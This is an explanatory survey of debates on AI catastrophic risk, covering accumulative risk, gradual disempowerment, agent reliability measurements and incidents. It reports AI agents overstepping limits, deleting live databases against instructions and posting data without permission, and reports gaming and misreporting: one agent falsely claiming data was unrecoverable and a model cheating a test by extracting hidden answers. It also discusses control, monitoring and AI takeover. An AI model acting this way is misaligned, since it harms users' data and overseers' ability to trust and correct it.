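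### Whether to set aside "speculative" risks

The AI Futures Project says that Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between speculative and other risks is incoherent, and that it would be a bad guide to policy even if it made sense.

The rebuttal challenges the distinction between speculative and other risks by pointing to nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not class as speculative. Forecasters also disagree widely about its likelihood. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. For both nuclear war and loss of control, the decisive facts may be ones nobody yet knows, such as a government's plans for an invasion or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. The rebuttal also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor list the erosion of social trust as a serious risk, although nobody has a precise model of how AI will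 affect trust and it might even improve it.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat catastrophe differently because, they argue, a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, and estimates of its probability vary by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust exact figures, but it does not distinguish catastrophe from the erosion of trust as clearly as they need it to.

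The objection about policy draws on the early weeks of Covid-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought. One extrapolated from the rapid growth in cases, while the other doubted that the worst would happen, because most of the time the world does not change very quickly. The doubters were right that predictions of a global pandemic depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as easily outside China, but the pandemic happened anyway. The AI Futures Project concludes that people who are very unsure about a danger should act on their best estimate rather than as if they were certain of being safe.

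The rebuttal acknowledges that some scares come to nothing, like the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. Covid-19 also differs from AI in that case counts in 2020 measured the spread of the disease itself, whereas tests of AI capability measure only one of the things that a loss of control would require. Covid-19 is a good argument for preparing before the evidence is complete, but it cannot show how much preparation AI deserves.

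Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, but they object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They do not say that governments should ignore the risk, and the AI Futures Project admits that it inferred that view from their essay. The narrower disagreement is over whether an unproven danger can justify limits on what developers do.

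### Preparing before the danger is close

Narayanan and Kapoor also see no need to plan for whatever follows the world they describe. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They give no dates, but the AI Futures Project guesses from the comparison that they mean a gap of 50 to 100 years, and argues that even a gap that long would be no reason to wait. It lists problems that earlier action would have eased, including antibiotic resistance, housing shortages and climate change. It accepts that distant dangers are harder to prevent, which makes early work less valuable but not worthless.

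Those problems were easier to prepare for than AI in one respect, because people could see how they worked long before they became severe. Preparations for a machine that nobody understands could be wasted, as rules for electricity written in 1780 would have been. This objection is weaker now than when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, because researchers can study deception and resistance to shutdown in existing systems. Kapoor and Narayanan have also become less confident about control, which brings the two sides closer.

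Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project still disagree about how long control can work without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor favour auditing, monitoring and limited access. They argue that a model that judged the safety of each request itself would need extensive information about its users, and that giving it this information would create new security risks. The AI Futures Project values the same controls while AI is close to human level, mainly as a way to gain time.

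The paper argues that relying on these safeguards against a far more capable system would be like relying on ordinary internet security to keep out a national intelligence service. Spy agencies protect their computers, but they also work hard to make sure that their own staff are not spying for someone else. The comparison makes sense if AI systems come to outthink the people overseeing them, which is the part of the argument that depends most on forecasts.

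### What the critics find missing

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the assumptions behind such forecasts in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, and at least two of them read each paper. A considerable share of the papers linked a loss of control to AI becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous, often without showing how that could happen. Many gave probabilities or dates for future events, which the reviewers think make speculation look precise. Almost none discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics that AI depends on. The reviewers conclude that these scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

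The criticism about consciousness applies to those papers but not to the argument here, which concerns only what AI systems do. The complaint about chips and investment is harder to dismiss, because a forecast of rising capability assumes a continued supply of both. Bareis and colleagues praise an earlier paper by Thorstad as one of the few exceptions. He argued that rapid self-improvement would run into physical limits on chips and falling returns from research, and that predicting it is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

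Thorstad's objection is a serious problem for the idea that machines will come to exceed people as far as people exceed mice. Loss of control might not require so large a gap. The AI Futures Project argues that even without superintelligence, people would face huge numbers of systems as capable as the brightest humans and running many times faster. Those systems would still need chips and electricity, but not an endless acceleration in intelligence.

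The review acknowledges that its databases do not cover every publication or view, and that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Its search also predates the experiments and incidents of 2025 and 2026. It does raise the useful question of whether the person giving a warning has an interest in drawing attention to AI. Amodei runs a company that benefits when people believe AI is powerful, although a slowdown could also cost it money. Days before his essay, two former Anthropic safety researchers, who had less obvious reasons to promote the company, raised the same worry, saying publicly that existential threats were getting too little attention (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*).

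Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. She is more worried that using AI to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, which summarises interviews by WIRED. Her demand for rigorous evaluation suits nuclear plants because engineers have decades of experience operating them. For loss of control, researchers can meet that demand only in part, by testing separate abilities. Governments that waited for evidence of the whole event would be too late to prevent it.

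## The view that ordinary failures can add up to a catastrophe

Both sides described so far usually treat harms such as faked recordings, lost jobs and broken software as separate from the collapse of civilisation. Other writers think these harms could eventually cause such a collapse, without any AI system seizing power. If they are right, choosing between ordinary failures and catastrophe is partly a mistake.

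### Decisive and accumulative risk

The usual terms for this position come from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). The paper defines an existential catastrophe as one that would either kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A decisive risk is the possibility that an abrupt event causes such a catastrophe, as in the paper-clip thought experiment. An accumulative risk is the possibility that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas does little harm but the total may do irreversible damage.

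In her account, many AI systems first do separate kinds of damage, such as spreading fabricated news or putting office staff out of work. The damage then spreads because the economy, politics and the armed forces depend on one another. For example, people who have lost their income may be more willing to believe a fabricated story about the government, and a government that people distrust may struggle to raise taxes to support the unemployed. As these effects build up, society becomes less able to correct itself, and each new disruption is more likely to make the others worse. Eventually, a shock that institutions would once have absorbed sets off a chain of failures.

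Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment she calls the perfect storm MISTER, which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, disinformation hinders efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

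The scenario makes the mechanism easy to picture but is poor evidence for it. Losing power across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier harms added. A better test would be a modest shock that a healthy society would survive and a weakened one would not.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any of them, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic does show that a shock can spread fast, but connections between countries also helped with recovery, since scientists in several countries shared data and had vaccines within a year.

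### How harms make one another worse

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) is more specific about how the harms interact. Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that together they will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and that the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. He calls this a polycrisis. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept some of his starting assumptions: power stays spread among many governments and companies, change is slow enough for people to follow, and nobody builds an AI agent with limitless ambitions.

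In his account, the harms interact mainly by reducing society's capacity to deal with any problem. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which weakens the state. Responding to frequent attacks and accidents uses up money and staff, as Covid-19 did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms, so those with the most power to fix them have less reason to do so. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

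A hypothetical benefits office makes 1,000 payment errors a month, and its caseworkers can correct up to 1,500. If a computer outage corrupts another 3,000 records, the caseworkers can use their 500 spare corrections a month to clear the backlog in six months.

Criminals then start sending fabricated letters and voice messages in the agency's name. People stop trusting the genuine ones and ask staff to confirm them, which takes staff as much time each month as making 250 corrections. That leaves the agency with time for only 250 spare corrections a month, so it would need 12 months to recover from the same outage.

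Because the public no longer trusts the agency, politicians easily cut its budget, and the agency replaces some caseworkers with an AI system to save money. Errors rise to 1,100 a month, and the remaining staff can correct at most 1,400. Without the fake letters, the agency could still correct 300 more errors than it makes each month, and it would recover from the outage in 10 months. The fake letters reduce that margin to 50, so recovery takes 60 months. The fakes alone would add six months to the recovery and the automation alone would add four, but together they add 54. With another 50 errors a month, the agency would never catch up.

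Nobody in this example intended the result, and no AI system had a harmful goal. But the same arithmetic makes small repairs unusually valuable. If the agency hired enough temporary staff to correct another 250 records a month, its recovery time would fall from 60 months to 10. One agency's failure is also much less serious than the collapse of civilisation, which would require many institutions to run out of spare capacity at about the same time, with none able to rescue the others.

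Bales suggests several ways a weakened society could end in permanent catastrophe. A few people or states could use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep power indefinitely. AI systems could also end up making most important decisions while pursuing targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of what people care about. A society in polycrisis would also be slower to notice an AI takeover and less able to agree on a response, so a takeover that would fail today might succeed. This gives people who worry only about takeover a reason to care about ordinary failures too.

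Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to investigate. He compares his method to NASA's studies of how a space mission could fail, and he deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI might help, such as strengthening cyber defences. This is a reasonable way to find dangers, but it can't show how likely they are, because their likelihood also depends on the helpful effects.

### Gradual disempowerment

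A society might also keep working smoothly while people lose their influence over it. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) was an early statement of this worry, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because those systems cannot run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

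Firms need workers and have to pay them. Workers spend their wages, so firms make what workers want to buy. Kulveit and colleagues note that around 60% of US economic output has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. If AI did most of the work, the income that now goes to workers would go to whoever owned the AI systems, and firms would have less reason to produce what ordinary people need. A company that kept human staff and oversight could lose business to a faster, cheaper competitor that did not.

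Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers who depend on income tax have a reason to keep their citizens educated and productive, and rulers who depend on human soldiers risk having their orders refused. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which relies largely on outside income such as oil revenue. Such states need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. If AI also did the work of police and soldiers, a government could survive without much public cooperation.

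The comparison supports a tendency, but not an inevitable result. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, although it was one before it found oil and still taxes its citizens. Pensioners also fit the pattern poorly, because they do little paid work but politicians court their votes. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections could continue but matter less as politicians came to rely on AI systems to propose, draft and explain laws.

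They make a similar argument about culture. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss material could keep such an ideology going even after it destroyed its followers.

Kulveit and colleagues think that using one of these systems to protect people's influence over another could backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives every citizen an income. The income replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend for their living on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, to build support for further automation in government and among the public.

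In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have little say over what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the worse outcome as a chain in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses, which leave people unable to meet their basic needs. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to come from how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their income. Making each AI system do exactly what its owner wants would not be enough, because the owners' competing interests drive the process.

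### Losing control when nothing gains it

In gradual disempowerment, control passes to something else, but in the cases of pure disruption that Chin and colleagues describe, it disappears. They define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook lacks control over whether he eats, even though nobody is stopping him.

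They list four things that control requires. A person or organisation must be able to set and change goals. It also needs a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and parts whose aims are compatible. The benefits office in the example still has its goal and could switch off its AI system at any time, but it no longer has the capacity to deal with the outage. It has therefore lost control of its payments, even though no machine has gained control of them.

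Chin and colleagues' definition usefully corrects the assumption that a loss of control needs a capable, disobedient AI. But they acknowledge that losses of control in their sense have long been possible, and an ordinary power cut could cause one. To count as a catastrophe, a loss would also have to be widespread and very hard to reverse, and meeting the definition doesn't show that it is.

### Whether societies correct the harms

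Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most direct criticism of these arguments in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He says that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes harms worse but leave out the feedback that would limit them. People in their scenarios do little to resist disaster, but he argues that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers later attacked threshing machines, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand limits on the use of AI. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently.

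The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed the problem, companies and governments would be under pressure not to stop the process, and AI surveillance could help a state break up protests before they grew. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots, and she allows for temporary recoveries. But neither account includes much successful resistance. Jedlička's historical examples do not fill that gap very well, since he concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from cases that turned out well. Societies may fail to escape this technological trap even though they have escaped many others.

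Harms are probably more likely to compound when they are hard to see and when they damage the institutions that would fix them. If an outage stops everyone's benefits on the same day, people will complain to politicians within hours, but they may not if errors rise slowly over several years and across thousands of claimants. Errors are also harder to correct if the public no longer believes the auditor who reports them. Later sections examine how strong the evidence is that AI weakens trust and institutions. Even if it does, that would support only the early steps of the argument, and the damage might still not outpace the repairs.

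### What evidence could count against it

A theory of slow decline is hard to disprove. If nothing has collapsed by 2040, its supporters can say that society has not yet reached the threshold, and if things improve for a while, they can call it a temporary recovery. Kasirzadeh leaves where the thresholds lie to later work and says that computer simulations are still needed to test the idea. Jedlička thinks that fear of advanced AI could provoke a political upheaval that changes how the technology develops, which he calls a "social singularity". If a warning about disempowerment led people to prevent it, its failure to come true would not show that the warning was wrong.

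Parts of the argument are easier to test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much popular culture people still create. If AI took over a lot of work but labour's share stayed near 60%, that would be strong evidence against the economic part of their case. Researchers could test the claim that harms compound by comparing how long similar agencies take to recover from similar outages when they have automated heavily, lost public trust, both, or neither. If agencies with both problems recovered about as fast as the separate effects would predict, the harms would be adding up but not compounding. None of these tests could show in advance that a decline would be permanent, which is what would make it existential.

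Narayanan and Kapoor argue that harms of this kind, like those of the Industrial Revolution, are very serious but unlikely to be existential. Kulveit and colleagues would reject the comparison because factory owners and governments needed workers, which gave workers leverage when they went on strike. A strike has much less force if the employer can replace everyone with software.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether economies and governments will keep needing people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they will. Narayanan's warning about AI-run companies shows that he shares some of the fear about where disempowerment would lead, but he thinks people can refuse to let it happen. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition puts any single firm or country that refuses at a disadvantage. This is a good argument that people would have to refuse together, but it doesn't show that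 they couldn't.

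## How unreliable AI causes system failures

The slow decline that Kasirzadeh and Bales describe would start with ordinary mistakes, many of them in software. AI systems keep getting better at hard tasks, but a routine request that succeeded yesterday can still fail today. How common ordinary failures become depends partly on how wide this gap between capability and reliability is and how fast it closes.

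### What the reliability tests found

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies the gap. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan already expected poor reliability to slow the spread of AI. The team chose its measures before running any experiments, to keep that expectation from influencing the choice.

The team based its four-part definition of reliability on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes when a tool breaks or a user rewords a request. Predictability is whether its stated confidence helps a user tell good answers from bad ones. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks rules, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

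The researchers measured consistency by running each task five times. An agent that succeeded in a proportion *p* of those runs scored (2*p* − 1)² for the task. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because both results are consistent. Three successes out of five score only 0.04.

Suppose two agents each get 60% of their work right. One always succeeds at the same 60 jobs in 100 and fails at the other 40, so its owner can give those 40 to a person. The other has a 60% chance of succeeding at any job. If it handled refunds for an airline, it might pay one passenger and refuse another with an identical claim, and nobody could tell in advance which cases needed checking. The first agent scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.04.

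Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web and work with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They also reworded each instruction in five ways and made the agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time.

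Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily on both sets of tasks. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed in another run, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but on GAIA several did much worse when the researchers reworded a request.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported consistency scores between 30% and 75% in *New Paper*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper. The team later corrected an error in its consistency calculation, so the range may have changed, but the revised paper still finds low consistency in every model.

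Other results were better. Newer models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation. Their confidence also matched their average success rate more closely. This match is of limited use, because an agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right matches perfectly without indicating which answers are wrong. On GAIA, newer models were no better than older ones at identifying their own failures, and some were worse.

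The researchers tested agents on only two sets of tasks, a narrow sample of what agents do, and used another AI model to judge safety. Faulty test tasks can also make agents look less reliable than they are. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. On those, the agents were more accurate than on the full set and their confidence looked much better justified, because the faulty tasks had marked some correct answers as wrong.

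The reliability score also deliberately leaves out how often an agent succeeds, so failures can become less common while the score stays flat. If accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, failures fall from 20 in 100 to five, even if the remaining five are just as hard to predict. Rabanser and colleagues reply that in high-stakes work without human review, unpredictable mistakes would still matter until an agent was right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time.

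### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete, where length means the time a person would take. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on more than 100 tasks, mostly in software, and runs each AI agent six times on every task. METR then fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times out of five. The agent usually works several times faster than a person, so these horizons don't show how long it can run.

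A model's time horizon is much shorter when it must succeed more often. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam gives its 80% horizon as four hours. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. Extending the same curve from those two figures would put the 99% horizon at about ten minutes or less, but nobody has tested whether the curve holds that far.

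METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR expects a similar trend for the length of tasks that models can finish at higher success rates.

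Reliability is hard to measure partly because testers must decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the researchers scored cheating. They detected cheating more often than in any other public model they had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. A customer who had asked for working software would call that a failure, so counting such runs as successes would overstate the model's reliability.

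Results are also much lower on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

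Naam uses company data of this kind to estimate that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests are more than 30 times longer. Some of the difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and a specialist who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the large gap that remains to real work being messier than a test that a computer can mark.

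Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found something similar at the research group Epoch AI. She gave real tasks from the group's work to six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capability. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

METR's results are compatible with those of Rabanser and colleagues, who define reliability differently. The paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. It uses "reliability" to mean succeeding more often, which Rabanser and colleagues deliberately exclude from their score. An agent can complete longer tasks than before and still be just as erratic on tasks at the edge of its ability.

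### Why small error rates matter in long tasks

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To complete a 100-step task 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

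This calculation assumes that every step is equally risky and that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. TinyFish's *the exponent borrows two things nobody has measured* objects that there is no evidence for such a single success rate. Dropping that assumption can change the answer a lot. Suppose that nine tasks in ten are easy, with 99.9% success per step, and the tenth is hard, with 90.9%. The average is still 99% per step, but the agent now completes 81% of its 100-step tasks, because most of its mistakes fall in the hard tasks, which it almost always fails.

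Real agents seem to be somewhere in between. METR found that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Checking and retrying steps also helps. If a check catches 90% of mistakes and the agent retries those steps with its usual 99% success rate, its success rate rises to about 99.9% per step. It would then complete about 90% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%. If the check caught only half of the mistakes, the agent would complete about 60%.

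These gains depend on the check catching what the agent missed. A second copy of the same model may misread an instruction in the same way, and the agent's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out correct answers. The gains also depend on the mistake being reversible. An agent can rewrite a bad line of code, but it can't bring back a deleted database by repeating the step. A check on a destructive command therefore has to come before the agent runs it.

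### When a small fault becomes a large accident

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Perrow set out to explain why small faults sometimes grow into disasters. He concluded that what he called normal accidents happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot understand in time. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly triggers the next, and there is little slack in which to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both, and Perrow warned that adding safety devices could make matters worse by creating more parts to interact.

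Other researchers disputed how inevitable such accidents are. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem to meet both conditions, and found very few serious accidents. The group credited constant training, backup systems and a habit of reporting small errors. Perrow's conditions are therefore a better guide to where accidents can be expected than to how often they will happen.

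The flash crash of 6 May 2010 meets both conditions. According to the US regulators' joint report, an investment fund used an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, which are contracts to trade at a set price on a later date. The program set its selling speed by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Researchers still dispute how much of the crash this explains. The fall stopped after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, which was long enough to break the tight coupling. Shares recovered most of their losses within about half an hour.

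The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 had a simpler cause. The security company sent its customers an update that made its software look for a 21st piece of data when there were only 20, which crashed Windows on an estimated 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled flights for days. The fault did so much damage because airlines, hospitals and banks all relied on the same supplier.

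The trading programs followed fixed rules and CrowdStrike's fault was a conventional programming error, so modern AI caused neither event. The events are still useful comparisons because AI agents also act quickly and affect one another, and because many organisations depend on a few AI companies.

Perrow's two conditions do not cover this kind of shared dependence, which can turn scattered failures into simultaneous ones. If 1,000 companies each had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious AI failure on any given day, and their systems failed independently, about one company would fail each day, and others could help it or take over its customers. If they all used a model that failed everywhere at once, nothing would go wrong on most days, but about once every three years all 1,000 would fail together. The average number of failures would be the same, but no company would be able to help the others.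 Switching to another AI company would guard against a fault in one model, though perhaps not against weaknesses that all the models share. Rabanser and colleagues found similar reliability at all three companies they tested.

### What AI tools have broken so far

The accidents on record are much smaller. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose service builds apps from plain-language requests. Despite instructions not to make changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrote that Lemkin could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised and said that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones. The agent was the direct cause of the deletion, but Replit's design had let it reach live data.

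The PocketOS deletion in April 2026 began with a similar confusion. According to TechSpot, the agent encountered a mismatch in its login credentials while working in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, assuming this would affect only the test environment. Live Science reported that customers lost reservations and that some could not find records for people who had arrived to collect their cars. Staff rebuilt bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

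In the first days after the deletion, *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds* (Kamel, 2026) reported that PocketOS had permanently lost everything newer than a months-old backup. PocketOS later recovered its data, so the lasting damage was smaller than it first seemed, as in the Replit case.

The accident only partly meets Perrow's conditions. The agent, the access permissions and the cloud storage interacted in a way that Crane had not foreseen, and nine seconds was too short for anyone to step in. But keeping the only recent backups on the same volume as the live data was known to be bad practice, and Perrow's term covers accidents that happen even under good management.

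Later models still make these mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 treated a live database as a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had given the agent unrestricted permissions, and backups restored only part of the data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. Both stories appear to rely on the users' own accounts.

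AI tools have also exposed data. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta posted an analysis of company and user data on an internal forum without permission, according to Harvey (2026) in *This Week in AI*. Meta treated it as a "Sev 1" security incident, a level it uses for major outages and data breaches. Harvey reports no hacking, so the agent's own action was the immediate cause, although somebody at Meta must have given it access to the data and the forum. He does not say how long the exposure lasted or whether the data reached anyone outside the company. He concludes that Meta cannot control its agents once they are in use, but one incident is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

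The best-known outage at a large company is still Amazon's 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Amazon acknowledged the interruption but not that its coding agent was to blame. Disputes like this are hard to settle because a company that sells an AI tool and a user who gave it too much access each have a reason to blame the other. The agents' apologies do not help much either. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent what had happened, it fluently listed the rules it had broken, but a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process that led to the deletion.

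In each deletion, the AI took a destructive action nobody had asked for, and ordinary precautions would have prevented or limited the loss. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their tests could have revealed the weakness in Replit's agent before its release. That is plausible, but they reached this conclusion in hindsight and did not run the tests on that agent.

### Whether people would have done better

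People also delete databases by accident. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores software code, ran a delete command on the live database server, thinking he was on its copy. He noticed within a second or two, but by then most of the data was gone. GitLab then discovered that several of its backup methods had not been working. Its service was down for about 18 hours, and it permanently lost around six hours of data. The accident was much like the one at PocketOS, except that a person ran the command instead of an AI agent and the loss was slightly worse.

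A fair comparison would therefore measure how often people and agents make such mistakes when they do the same work with the same access. We can't calculate those rates from the incidents, because nobody reports the jobs that went well. One difference is that human mistakes vary from person to person. Fifty engineers at a company are unlikely to all misread the same command on the same afternoon, but 50 copies of one model might.

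Reliability could also improve faster than its critics expect. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that agents would be fully reliable in about three years if their scores kept rising in a straight line. They do not expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. OpenAI's figures give some support to the optimists, since success on its two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, to 46%. But the dispute is about progress above 90%, and 46% is still well below that.

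Accidents can increase even as AI systems fail less often per job, because people give more work to systems they trust. If an agent's failure rate fell from 10% to 1% while its owner gave it 100 times as many jobs, the total number of failures would rise tenfold. Use is growing fast in some places. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at the prices it charges customers, 62% more than in September. Whether accidents also increase depends on how much of the work people review before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful to a programmer who checks its code, but it would be dangerous if it ran a database unsupervised.

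Nobody has shown that an AI tool in ordinary use has caused an accident on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage. Each documented loss hit a single organisation, and most of the victims recovered within days. This is good evidence that companies can absorb the failures of today's agents, which they use mainly for coding and office work. It is weaker evidence about agents that might one day run power grids or payment systems, where a wrong command could affect millions of people before anyone could reverse it.

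Better reliability would make such an accident less likely, but it would also remove one obstacle to a loss of control, because a more reliable AI would make fewer of the mistakes that would expose a long secret plan. The improvements that would let a company trust an agent with 1,000 steps of bookkeeping would also make the agent better at completing an equally long task that its owner did not want.

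## How AI produces misplaced trust and mistrust

An unreliable AI system does less damage when its users notice its mistakes, but they often miss them because they trust the system too much. Users may also distrust a system that works well and lose its benefits. AI can also make people doubt one another, for example when they reject a genuine recording because it might be fake. Reducing one of these problems can make another worse.

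Suppose a doctor would judge 850 of 1,000 scans correctly on her own, while an AI system would judge 920 correctly. She makes 80 mistakes if she always follows the AI, but 150 if a warning about AI errors leads her to ignore the AI. The warning lowers her trust in the AI's 920 correct judgments as well as its 80 wrong ones, but she needs a way to tell them apart.

### Too much trust and too little

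Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice and miss problems the machine did not flag, according to decades of research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026).

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

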